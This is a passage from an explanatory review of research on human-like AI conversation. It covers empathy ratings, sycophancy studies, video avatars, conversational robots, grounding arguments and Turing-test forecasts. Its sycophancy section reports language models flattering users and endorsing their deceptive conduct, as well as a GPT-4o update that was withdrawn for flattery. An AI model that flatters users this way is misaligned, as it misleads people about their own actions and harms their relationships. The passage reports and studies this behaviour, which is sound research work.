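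People respond less favorably to a message when they believe AI wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but that recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. In 2025 Rubin and colleagues isolated the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants read AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive than the others did. The difference was largest for replies that offered shared feeling and care, presumably because such a reply means little if the writer feels nothing.

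The AI label doesn't always cancel the advantage, though. In Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies by people, including trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which was which. This is compatible with the finding by Rubin and colleagues, who kept the words the same and changed only the name on them, so they measured how much the label alone lowered ratings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured the combined effect of the label and the AI's better wording. Judging a reply to a stranger is also different from receiving one, because someone who is upset may want to know that somebody cares, however good the phrasing.

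Most of these experiments judged single replies, but support in real life takes many turns. Chen, Lin and colleagues tested longer conversations in which a simulated person sought emotional support. In the ordinary chat format with reasoning, an automated judge scored their two models 1.69 and 1.72 out of 4 for overall quality, on a scale starting at 0. The team also examined 18 conversations in each format. In the ordinary format, the models drew out new information with a well-aimed question in only 2 of the 18, and never used it to give concrete help in the next reply. In the tool format, they drew out new information in 13 and used it in 7. The researchers chose these conversations because the tool format did well in them, so the contrast is exaggerated. But the weakness in the ordinary format matches the earlier finding that models ask fewer follow-up questions than human supporters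 do.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is one of the few social habits of language models that researchers have measured directly against people's. For example, suppose Ben falsely tells Ana he is ill to get out of moving a sofa, then asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. A friend might say it was a bit shabby, while a sycophantic chatbot would say he was right to protect his weekend.

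In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was at fault, the models took the writer's side about half the time.

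Strangers on Reddit are a harsh standard because they can be blunt without consequences, whereas friends often soften or withhold criticism. Part of the measured gap may therefore reflect the difference between friends and strangers. But a friend who always took Ben's side would at least know him, and Ana would complain to that friend about it.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects people in two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who got sycophantic replies became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. User ratings are therefore a poor measure of this skill, because they go up when the advice gets worse.

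Training on human approval seems to be one cause of sycophancy. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one. A clearer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Zhou and colleagues also suspected that human feedback had made GPT-4 so accommodating in SOTOPIA.

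Training on human approval can't be the only reason language models tend to agree with users. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models tended to repeat a user's stated opinions even before any training on feedback. People mostly talk to people who agree with them, so a model that has learned to continue text will predict agreement after a stated opinion. Feedback training can strengthen that tendency, or reduce it if raters mark flattery down.

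Developers have reduced flattery when they have tried to. On OpenAI's test, which uses prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in August 2025. The test has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 flatters more or less than a person would. Many users disliked the change and complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days, OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-4o back and made GPT-5 friendlier.

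## Does the progress extend to faces, gestures and robots?

Faces on a screen improved very quickly in 2026, while conversational robots improved more slowly. In October, people who had no reason to expect a machine had a one-minute video call with a new AI system, and about half took it for a person. In experiments published the same year, robots took one to ten seconds to begin a reply.

### What a video call adds

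When Ana phoned Ben about the sofa, she could tell from his silence that he was reluctant. On a video call she would also see him glance away. An AI system in Ben's place would have to watch and listen to Ana while producing synchronized speech, lip movements, expressions, gaze and gestures. It would have to keep some of this up while she spoke, because a listener with a frozen face looks odd.

Visual cues also resolve ambiguities that sound alone does not. If the user who says "Book a table for…" looks up and to one side during the pause, a partner who can see it knows to wait.

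Developers first gave voice systems a face by adding a second program that animates an avatar, an artificial on-screen person, to match the system's speech. Because the animation follows only that speech, the avatar can't nod along while the user is talking.

### Nvidia's VideoFDB benchmark

*VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures these skills using 237 clips from real video calls between two English speakers. Each clip centres on one of eleven kinds of event, such as a pause with the eyes turned away, a silent nod, laughter, or a gesture that interrupts the other person. The researchers, at Nvidia and David AI, play one person's sound and picture to a system in real time and record its response. GPT-4o then scores the response from 0 to 5 using written rules for each kind of event, rather than a single right answer, since there are many good ways to respond to a laugh.

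The perception score covers how a system reacts to the user's face and body, for example whether it waits when the user pauses to think. The generation score covers what the system does on screen, for example whether it looks concerned at the right moment. As a human reference, the researchers also scored the person on the other end of the original call, who received 4.20 for perception and 3.92 for generation.

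That human reference is lower than one might expect. Real people scored only 3.18 for using fitting nonverbal signals, which is one part of the generation score. Either people on video calls often use few such signals, or the judge misses some of them. The judge, GPT-4o, works from transcripts and other models' descriptions of the video and audio, so it could easily miss a slight frown.

In the first results, from May 2026, seeing the user didn't help. Mazumdar and colleagues ran seven models on the perception clips, once with sound and picture and once with sound alone. Six did worse with the picture, and the seventh did equally well. Most of the models received one picture a second, so they could miss a glance. But MiniCPM-o, the only model whose rate the researchers could change, did best at two pictures a second, and its speech became less coherent as the rate rose to ten. Another model,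 Mini-Omni2, described the user in 87% of the clips instead of answering.

The researchers also tested two avatars, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 for voice. The avatars talked fairly fluently but scored only 1.7 and 1.1 for nonverbal signals. Their median delays were 2.8 and 3.5 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for people.

### Griffin

On 1 October 2026 Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells video avatars, announced Griffin, a system with a different design (Tavus, *Griffin*). According to Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026), one component continuously tracks the user's voice and picture and decides more than once a second how to react. A second component turns those decisions into matching sound and video, in pieces of about a third of a second. Griffin is therefore full-duplex in pictures as well as sound, and can nod, murmur or change expression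 while the user is talking.

Tavus tested a preview version, Griffin-Lite, on people it recruited in the United States and Europe. The company told them they would talk to another participant about their hopes for the year. After a one-minute video call, 26 of 54 people (48%) judged their partner to be human, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 61%. The company's previous system had convinced 1 of 41 people. That system's true rate is unlikely to be above 13%, so the improvement is real even though both samples are small.

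Unlike in Jones and Bergen's three-party test, Tavus's participants weren't trying to find a machine, and the company asked about suspicion only at the end of the survey. Infobae's *Una IA convenció a la mitad de quienes hablaron con ella* (2026) objects that Tavus's test measures how soon people begin to distrust a face when nobody has given them a reason to, as in a scam call. More than half of the participants told Tavus it had never occurred to them that they might be talking to a machine. On those figures, at least two of the 28 who answered "AI" hadn't suspected it during the call, so the question itself seems to have prompted some of the answers.

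The other difference is that, as far as the published figures show, nobody in the study met a real person, so there is no human score to compare with the 48%. If participants would have called a real person human 66% of the time, as in one of the typed tests, then by the rough conversion used for those tests, Griffin would win about 37% of direct comparisons. If the figure were 90%, it would win about 17%. Neither is close to GPT-4.5's 73% in text, and people would probably be harder to fool if they knew a machine was present.

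Nvidia's benchmark supplies a comparison with people, and Nvidia, not Tavus, did the scoring. The table adds Griffin-Lite to the results from May.

| | Perception (0–5) | Generation (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| Griffin-Lite | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, sound only | 3.44 | – |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, sound and picture | 3.40 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 with Anam's avatar | – | 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 with Keyframe's avatar | – | 2.39 |

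Griffin-Lite closed 92% of the gap between the best earlier system and people on generation, and 38% on perception. The remaining 0.09-point gap on generation is smaller than the margin of error on any of the three ratings that make up the human score, so on this measure the on-screen behaviour is about as good as a person's. The measure doesn't cover whether the skin or hair looks real, and each clip is short.

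The change was fast. The older Tavus system in the comparison used a face-drawing model called Phoenix-4.5, which Tavus's publication list dates to 10 September, three weeks before Griffin. The company had been improving the separate parts of its chain since April 2024, and in September the result still convinced hardly anyone. Tavus credits the jump to joining perception, speech and movement in one system. That explanation serves the company's interests, but it is consistent with the finding by Mazumdar and colleagues that a chain can't produce signals during the user's turn.

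Other developers were moving in the same direction. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (June 2026) describes a model that learns to perceive, reason, speak, show that it is listening and handle interruptions as one process. *AVTR-1* (September 2026) is an openly released system whose fairly small network of 153 million parameters animates a face a few frames at a time. It uses the avatar's voice to drive speaking movements and the user's voice to drive listening movements, and runs in real time on consumer graphics cards.

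### Reading a face and making one

Griffin's lower score for perception fits a wider pattern of AI systems producing facial behaviour better than they respond to it. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine avatar systems in November on 216 clips of people whose words left something unsaid. In one clip, a woman recalling her parents' guests says "I had to do a play". One avatar answered playfully and praised her for entertaining them, but missed that she had felt obliged to perform.

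Annotators had marked what each speaker seemed to want and which signals showed it. An automated judge then scored every reply from −3 to 3, both for its general quality and for how well it met the need behind each signal. Zero means an ordinary reply, suitable when the signal calls for nothing special. All nine systems did well on quality, averaging between 1.01 and 2.03. Eight also scored above zero for responding to the purpose of what the speaker said, such as a complaint or a question. But all nine scored below zero for responding to facial behaviour, gaze, head movements and gestures.

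These negative scores are small, between −0.02 and −0.35, so the avatars mostly overlooked visible signals and rarely reacted to them inappropriately. Pan and colleagues have not yet checked their judge against human ratings, and a real listener would also overlook some of the signals. Still, even Emma, the system with the most human-like visible behaviour, showed the same pattern, so an avatar can look convincing without responding to the other person's face.

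Speed remains a problem for the openly available systems in the study. The fastest of the four took 4.9 seconds on average to produce a reply and its video and had the lowest scores, while the slowest took 23 seconds and had the highest.

### What recordings of two people make learnable

A model can learn to move a face in time with speech from film of one person talking, but to learn to listen, it needs recordings of both people in a conversation, because a nod makes sense only in relation to what the other person is saying. In *Seamless Interaction*, Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) describe the largest such collection they know of, which Meta recorded between June 2024 and May 2025. It contains 4,065 hours of face-to-face conversation between 4,284 people, some of them strangers and others friends, relatives or colleagues.

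In each hour-long session, a moderator gave the two people a series of separate prompts, each leading to two to ten minutes of talk or a game. One person might be prompted to ask about a time when somebody criticised their partner unfairly, and the partner to describe it. People rarely bully each other or bargain ruthlessly in a laboratory, so professional actors improvised about a third of the material to cover such behaviour.

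Researchers at Meta trained models that use the audio of both speakers to generate one speaker's face and body movements, including smiles and nods while listening. They asked people to compare 20-second clips of a computer-drawn figure that moved using either a model's output or the real person's movements. The best model's facial movements came close to the real ones, and raters could hardly tell the two best models' body movements from real ones.

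Agrawal and colleagues give two reasons why this comparison was biased towards the models. Converting a real person's movements into a drawn figure introduces jitter that the models' output doesn't have. Raters also tend to prefer lively movement, and real people are often rather still.

The versions that also received the other person's picture did worse. In the face study, adding it to an otherwise identical model lowered its ratings, and in the body study the version with the picture beat only movements taken at random from other clips. The figures also don't reliably make eye contact when the software places two of them face to face. The cameras filmed each person separately without recording where one stood relative to the other, so a model can't learn from the data where the other person's eyes are. *DyaPlex* (2026) describes a newer model built to follow a partner's speech and whole-body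 movement while producing its own, and notes that several earlier systems generated gestures without any view of the partner's gestures.

### How a language model operates a robot

A robot has to do what an avatar does with an actual body. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, did this with Sophia, a humanoid robot with a mechanical face that moves its head, arms and hands. Suppose a visitor comes back to Sophia and mentions a job interview. The system then works through these steps:

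1. A model that handles sound and pictures receives the visitor's voice and a camera image, and decides whether to look in its notes from earlier meetings or search the web.
2. It writes a reply.
3. A gesture planner proposes several sequences of poses to go with the reply. It can choose only from a library of poses that people have already checked on the robot, each with a name and a description in plain language.
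4. A reviewing model picks the best sequence or repairs it, for instance by adding a return to a neutral position.
5. A speech program produces the voice in short pieces, and another program works out the facial movements for each piece. The robot holds back each piece of sound until the matching movements are ready.
6. The robot starts each gesture according to how much of the speech it has produced so far.

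The language model chooses a pose by name instead of commanding the motors directly, and a fixed table converts the name into joint positions. This keeps the robot from attempting movements it can't physically make, but it also limits the robot to gestures that somebody has prepared. Cheng and colleagues explain that animation methods don't transfer directly to robots because an animated body can take nearly any pose, whereas a robot has fewer joints, and each joint and motor has limits.

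Sophia can also start a conversation. When the visitor is silent, the robot is idle and enough time has passed since they last spoke, a vision model decides from a single camera image whether to say something or wait, a judgment people also have to make in conversation.

### Talking to robots in practice

Outside the laboratory, delay is the most obvious problem. For *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot*, Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) put a small humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall for three weekdays in January 2026 to direct visitors to shops. The robot ran on a cascade with GPT-4o as its text model. It took 2.45 seconds on average to answer after a visitor finished speaking, about twelve times the average human gap.

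The team tried two ways to fill the wait. The robot opened its reply either with a stock phrase such as "I see" or with a few words chosen to suit the request. To choose those words, the robot used a small detector that estimated whether the point of the visitor's unfinished sentence was already clear. If the visitor said "McDonald's would be nice", the robot could prepare "The burger shop, …" before the sentence ended. The detector made this possible in 58% of cases.

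| Opening | Time to the robot's first words | Further gap before the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 s | – |
| Stock phrase | 0.94 s | 0.74 s |
| Words to suit the request | 1.15 s | 0.43 s |

Both methods more than halved the first silence. The second is closer to how people plan a reply while listening, but 20 of its 251 openings broke the conversation. Half of those were cut-off fragments, and most of the others were vague questions. For example, when a visitor asked where the Uniqlo was, the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?"

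Visitors' ratings of pace, naturalness, appropriateness and overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three versions. With only 30 questionnaires for each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People may also be more tolerant of pauses from a robot than from a person.

In the first workshops with *ELLA* (2026), a robot meant to help young children learn language at home, the robot took about 10 seconds to reply. Children talked over it, became frustrated or lost interest, and often gave their answers to a parent or a researcher instead. The developers then replaced its method for detecting when a child had finished speaking and had it start talking before it had generated the whole reply. The redesign, along with time to get used to the robot, made children more willing to talk to it directly.

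Robots also depend on people for information that a human partner would see. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026), a small humanoid robot called NAO played a word-association game and talked without human help, but a game master entered every move to update the language model on the state of the game. The robot's gaze followed a simple scheme, whereas a person would look at the board because the next clue was there. In one condition the robot looked mostly at the player's face and in the other mostly at the board, and in both it looked away within five seconds to avoid staring.

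There is no good way yet to measure how fast any of this is improving. Each team uses its own robot, tasks and questionnaire, and these vary far more than the chatbots in a typed test. Kennington, Mead and colleagues (2026) proposed a shared test only in October, in *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots*. It would cover requests for clarification, interruptions, signals such as nods, and time limits. They think that language models are now easy to add to robots, but that speech, quick interaction and collaboration remain hard.

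### Is a shortage of data holding bodies back?

People usually explain the lag by the scarcity of recordings of bodies in conversation, compared with text. The sizes of the datasets support this. Before Meta's collection, the largest comparable set of filmed conversations that Agrawal and colleagues list had 850 hours, all from video calls, and the best-known sets recorded in person had 100 hours or less. Meta's collection has 4,065 hours, or about 37 million words at 150 words a minute. Google trained its Meena chatbot on roughly a thousand times as many words.

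On-screen faces improved quickly, though, which suggests that a shortage of data isn't the main obstacle. One reason for their progress may be that film of single speakers is plentiful. When Pan and colleagues ran an automated search of four existing video collections for clips of people addressing somebody and implying more than they said, they found 28,548 candidates. Meta's project also shows that a company willing to pay can collect several times as much data as the previous largest collection in under a year.

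A shortage of film better explains the difference between generating facial expressions and reading them. Film of one person is enough to learn how a speaker moves, but learning how a listener responds, where systems still trail people, requires film of two people together. Even here, scarcity isn't the only cause. MiniCPM-o got worse when it received more pictures of the same user, which suggests a limit on how much a network can process at once. Collecting more film wouldn't remove that limit.

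Most of the robots' failures in these experiments were faults of the speech and language software and had little to do with bodies. They included a silence of 2.45 seconds, a sentence cut short and a vague reply to a clear question. The mall robot used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in the kind of chain that the best voice systems had abandoned by the summer of 2026. Robot builders can adopt the newer voice models, and some have begun to. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human-Robot Conversation* (2026) describes a robot that runs on a real-time model for sound and pictures, which calls other programs when needed. Delays should therefore fall quickly, about a year behind those of voice assistants.

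A shortage of data is most likely to matter for robots when they gesture. A recording of a person shrugging doesn't specify how Sophia's motors should move, so Cheng and colleagues relied on their library of poses. Researchers can also create data by asking people to rate a robot's gestures. For *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 250 people in five groups rated short videos of the robot Pepper making gestures that a language model had written. After each of the first four rounds, the researchers used the ratings to train the model further. Each round required filming the robot and finding 50 viewers, whereas developers can collect ratings of chatbot replies from millions of users during ordinary chats.

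## Does human-like conversation require a body?

A machine doesn't need a body to pass for a person in a short text chat. It does need senses, and sometimes limbs, to take part in a conversation about something happening in front of both speakers. Researchers still dispute whether it could understand words without ever having seen or touched anything. People who argue that progress based on text must soon stop often run three claims together:

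- *Understanding:* without senses or a body, a machine can't grasp what words mean.
- *Text:* without them, a machine will sooner or later write something that gives it away.
- *Shared scenes:* without them, a machine can't join in when people talk about the place they are in.

The forecast depends mostly on the claim about text. If that claim is true, chatbots will stall until machines with bodies catch up, and conversational robots are far behind chatbots.

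### Harnad's dictionary

The classic argument is about understanding. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more entries. Scholars do decipher dead languages from texts alone, but they already know another language and a good deal about the world. Somebody who had to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language would go round the dictionary forever. Symbol grounding is the link between words and the things they stand for, and Harnad argues that a rule-following program has no such link:

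1. The program handles its symbols purely by their shape.
2. Inside the program, symbols connect only to other symbols.
3. Symbols can't get their meaning only from other symbols that have none.
4. So the program's symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

ELIZA, which rearranged the user's words without using their meaning, fits this description. Harnad's solution was to build meaning up from the senses. A system would first learn which visual features distinguish horses from donkeys, and attach the word "horse" to animals with the horse features. Once it could also recognise stripes, it could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". This requires sensors but not limbs, and Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features.

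Harnad's argument doesn't imply that the program would converse badly. It builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules, and his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's even over a lifetime of testing. Harnad's later *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, explicitly distinguishes a Turing test of language alone from a harder one that also covers a robot's dealings with the things it talks about.

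### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a stronger claim. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only fall back on "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it is no help at all. The argument behind the story runs as follows:

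1. The meaning of an utterance is a link between its words and what the speaker wants to convey, which concerns something outside language.
2. Text contains only the words.
3. A learner can't work out a link from data that show only one end of it.
4. So a model trained on text alone can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.
5. Conversation about new situations will therefore expose it in the end.

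Step 4 concerns understanding and step 5 concerns text. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They also describe a model trained on every Java program on GitHub, but without data on what any program does when it runs. They think it would be unfair to expect that model to run one.

### World scopes

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, turned this line of thought into a ranking of what a machine can learn from. They call the levels "world scopes":

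1. small, carefully prepared collections of text
2. the written internet
3. sight and sound
4. action in a physical world
5. social life

The slogans in "Experience Grounds Language" are that nobody can learn language from the radio, from a television, or alone. The paper illustrates the point by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on internet text may pick up that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that has watched videos may have some idea of how they squash. Only one that has handled them can appreciate that an orange feels like a baseball in the hand but peels like a banana.

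Bisk and colleagues argue that people rarely write down what everyone can see and feel, but that readers need this knowledge to understand what people do write. They conclude that adding more text will bring smaller and smaller gains, and that models will need perception, action and social interaction to learn the rest. They had some evidence that gains were shrinking. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in stories, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters all scored within a few points of each other, below 68%. GPT-3, ten times the size of the largest of these, scored only 8 points higher.

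### The prediction about text

So far, the evidence has gone against the claim about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult. Two years later, interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

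That experiment is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it looks, because most interrogators made small talk, which their octopus also handles well. But questions about human experience, where one would expect the lack of a body to show, did little to expose the machine.

The failed prediction doesn't refute step 4, because today's chatbots are not the systems it describes. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that link text to something else. One example they give is Java code accompanied by tests that state what output a given input should produce. Developers now also train models on images, people's ratings, and the results of running code the models write. A defender of the octopus argument can therefore say that chatbots improved because they stopped learning from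 text alone. But none of these additions is a body, so even this defence gives no reason to expect chatbots to stop improving without one.

Bisk and colleagues were right to expect limits on what more text alone would do, at least for a while, as the plateau in OpenAI's text prediction after GPT-4 showed. But the reinforcement learning that kept improving models in those years required no cameras or hands. Developers also skipped a level of the ranking by training on users' reactions, which draws on social life without any action in a physical world. This still falls short of the lasting participant Bisk and colleagues had in mind, one that learns from its own experiences with people, because a chatbot's network retains nothing between turns.

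Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Infants learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. This is good evidence about children, who hear little language compared with what large language models are trained on. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Children may be able to learn from so much less because they have senses and other people around them.

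### Meaning from relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's first step. They think a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and people would still call it a stamp if somebody paid for it to get a letter delivered. Connections to "payment", "letter" and "delivery" define the word, rather than any particular object or appearance. Words like "justice" have no visible object, and people can reason about things that can't exist, such as perpetual motion machines.

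If meaning works like this, text carries a lot of information about it. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can infer the concepts from the writing, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus is missing something because it doesn't know what a coconut looks like. They compare it to a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O but still has a concept of water, though an incomplete one. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and bodily experience would add to it.

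The reply works better for "stamp" and "justice" than for "coconut". Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general difficulty that any number of webs of relations could be internally consistent, so something else has to make one of them a description of this world.

### Reference through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for that extra ingredient in theories of how brain states come to be about things. Most of these theories require both a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function it can fail to perform. Smoke can't be mistaken because it has no such function, but a brain cell that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake if it fires when there is no edge.

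They argue that a language model can have both a causal connection to the world and a job. Its connection runs through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, so their connection to it is just as indirect, yet they can talk about it. The job comes from human feedback. A network trained only to predict text does its job perfectly if it predicts a falsehood that somebody really wrote, but once raters reward true answers, giving a false one is a failure to do its job.

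Training a model on people's ratings can also encourage sycophancy, because it rewards pleasing the raters as well as telling the truth. Checking programs by running them avoids this problem, but only for subjects where a computer can do the checking.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body wouldn't solve the problem by itself. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would form rich connections between words, sights and movements. But like a language model, it would learn only from records that people's lives had produced. So if language models lack reference because they have no direct contact with things, this network lacks it too. The argument answers Harnad well on reference, but as the two philosophers say explicitly, it doesn't show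 that models understand anything.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model can understand language from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of NLP researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In August 2026, a textbook-style introduction, *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, still taught that text alone lacks the connection Harnad described. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick notes that informed people disagree about how much human meaning depends on the senses. She therefore suggests looking for concepts where the senses ought to matter and checking whether models get those wrong.

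### Colour without sight

Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do, so language can supply much of what a missing sense would have taught. These studies don't show that language could replace all the senses at once, because blind people can still touch, hear and move. Xu and colleagues note that touch and sensations from inside the body overlap with visual knowledge. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, describe human concepts in general as joint products of the senses and language.

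Models trained on text also learn about colour and space. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that computers use to display them. GPT-3 could then give suitable numbers for names it hadn't been shown. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" on small maps drawn with text characters, and could apply them to rotated maps. Smaller models could not do this. Getting new colours right is better evidence that a model has learned about colour than a resemblance between its colour words and real colours, because it is much harder to do by accident. One can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things, so a resemblance proves little by itself.

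### Smell, touch and movement

Xu and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 English words on 18 features, using the same instructions people had received. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, don't refer directly to the senses. Six concern the senses, such as how much one experiences "flower" by smelling, and five concern movements of parts of the body. For each model, the table shows the number of features on which the researchers found no sign that the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

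| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The match is worse for sensory features than for abstract ones, and worst for movement, as one would expect if experience matters. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement matches worst either because people write less about it or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body.

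Adding images seems to have helped most where sight is involved. GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 for features that people rated as more closely related to vision, and this relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained only 26%. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual words are had a correlation of 0.27 with people's ratings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4. For ratings of foot and leg movement, the correlation rose less, from 0.38 to 0.58.

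Images can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also agreed with people on taste about as well as people agree with each other. In human ratings, taste has almost no connection with sight. The two models also differed in ways that OpenAI hasn't published, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the images.

A model can also improve on these ratings without gaining a new sense. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and movement ratings. The similarity between how the model and people arrange words by these features rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58 and also improved the model's movement ratings.

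Either the model already had much of the relevant knowledge and learned to use it, or it learned how people tend to fill in such questionnaires. A version trained on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form improved much less at giving ratings, which gives some support to the second explanation.

### Knowing and mentioning

Rating tests may also make models seem more like people than they are, because a question about smell reminds the model that smell is relevant. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) avoided such reminders by giving 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asking what came to mind. The models listed more words that merely go with the noun, and fewer feelings and inner states, than people did. The researchers also counted how often each noun drew each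 kind of answer. The best model's counts correlated with people's at 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better.

When the same models instead rated words on features such as emotion and touch, the best reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models can identify that a word involves feelings when prompted, but are less likely than people to mention those feelings unprompted.

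This matters for the claim about text because people in conversation mostly choose for themselves what to mention. The difference is statistical and spread across hundreds of words, so a classifier might detect it, but a person chatting for five minutes would probably miss it. A persona prompt might also reduce the difference, since it changed so much else about GPT-4.5's style. But this is one of the few measured differences in wording that hasn't shrunk as models have grown, so it would be sensible for longer Turing tests to look for it.

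### What a shared scene requires

The claim about shared scenes is true, but it has less to do with learning than the other claims do. When Ana says "bit more" on the stairs, Ben needs to see the sofa and the banister, and he needs arms to move the sofa. Even if a model's word "sofa" refers to sofas as well as anyone's does, the model can't know which way this one is tilting. The octopus story doesn't test the ability to use a shared scene, because B is on another island and can't see the bear either.

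How much of a body a machine needs depends on the task. Somebody directing a walker over the phone needs to know where the walker is and which way they are facing, but doesn't need to be able to walk. A camera and a voice would be enough to talk a person through changing a tyre. Bisk and colleagues set a higher standard for physical action, requiring that nobody could list all the machine's possible actions and their consequences in advance. A robot like Sophia, which picks its gestures from a fixed library, falls short of this standard because its actions can be listed, even if their consequences can't.

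Giving a machine the right equipment doesn't guarantee that it can use it. Most models in Nvidia's video-call test did worse when they could see the user, and none of the arguments about meaning addresses this difficulty. Problems with movement may be harder to fix, because movement is where text-trained models match people least and recordings are scarcest. A perfect score on the movement ratings would show only that a model has learned facts such as that people kick with their feet, not that it could place a robot's feet on stairs.

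## What do forecasts say, and how good have they been?

Forecasters on the main prediction sites mostly expect a machine to pass a long typed Turing test around 2029. Their estimates depend heavily on who judges, what counts as passing and whether anyone will hold the test. In autumn 2025, forecasters on one site gave Ray Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet with Mitchell Kapor, while those on another gave him 52%, although both sites referred to the same rules.

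### The rules of the 2029 bet

Kapor predicted in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges exchange text messages with four candidates: a computer and three people they don't know. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human, and all may invent a life story. The computer has to reach two marks:

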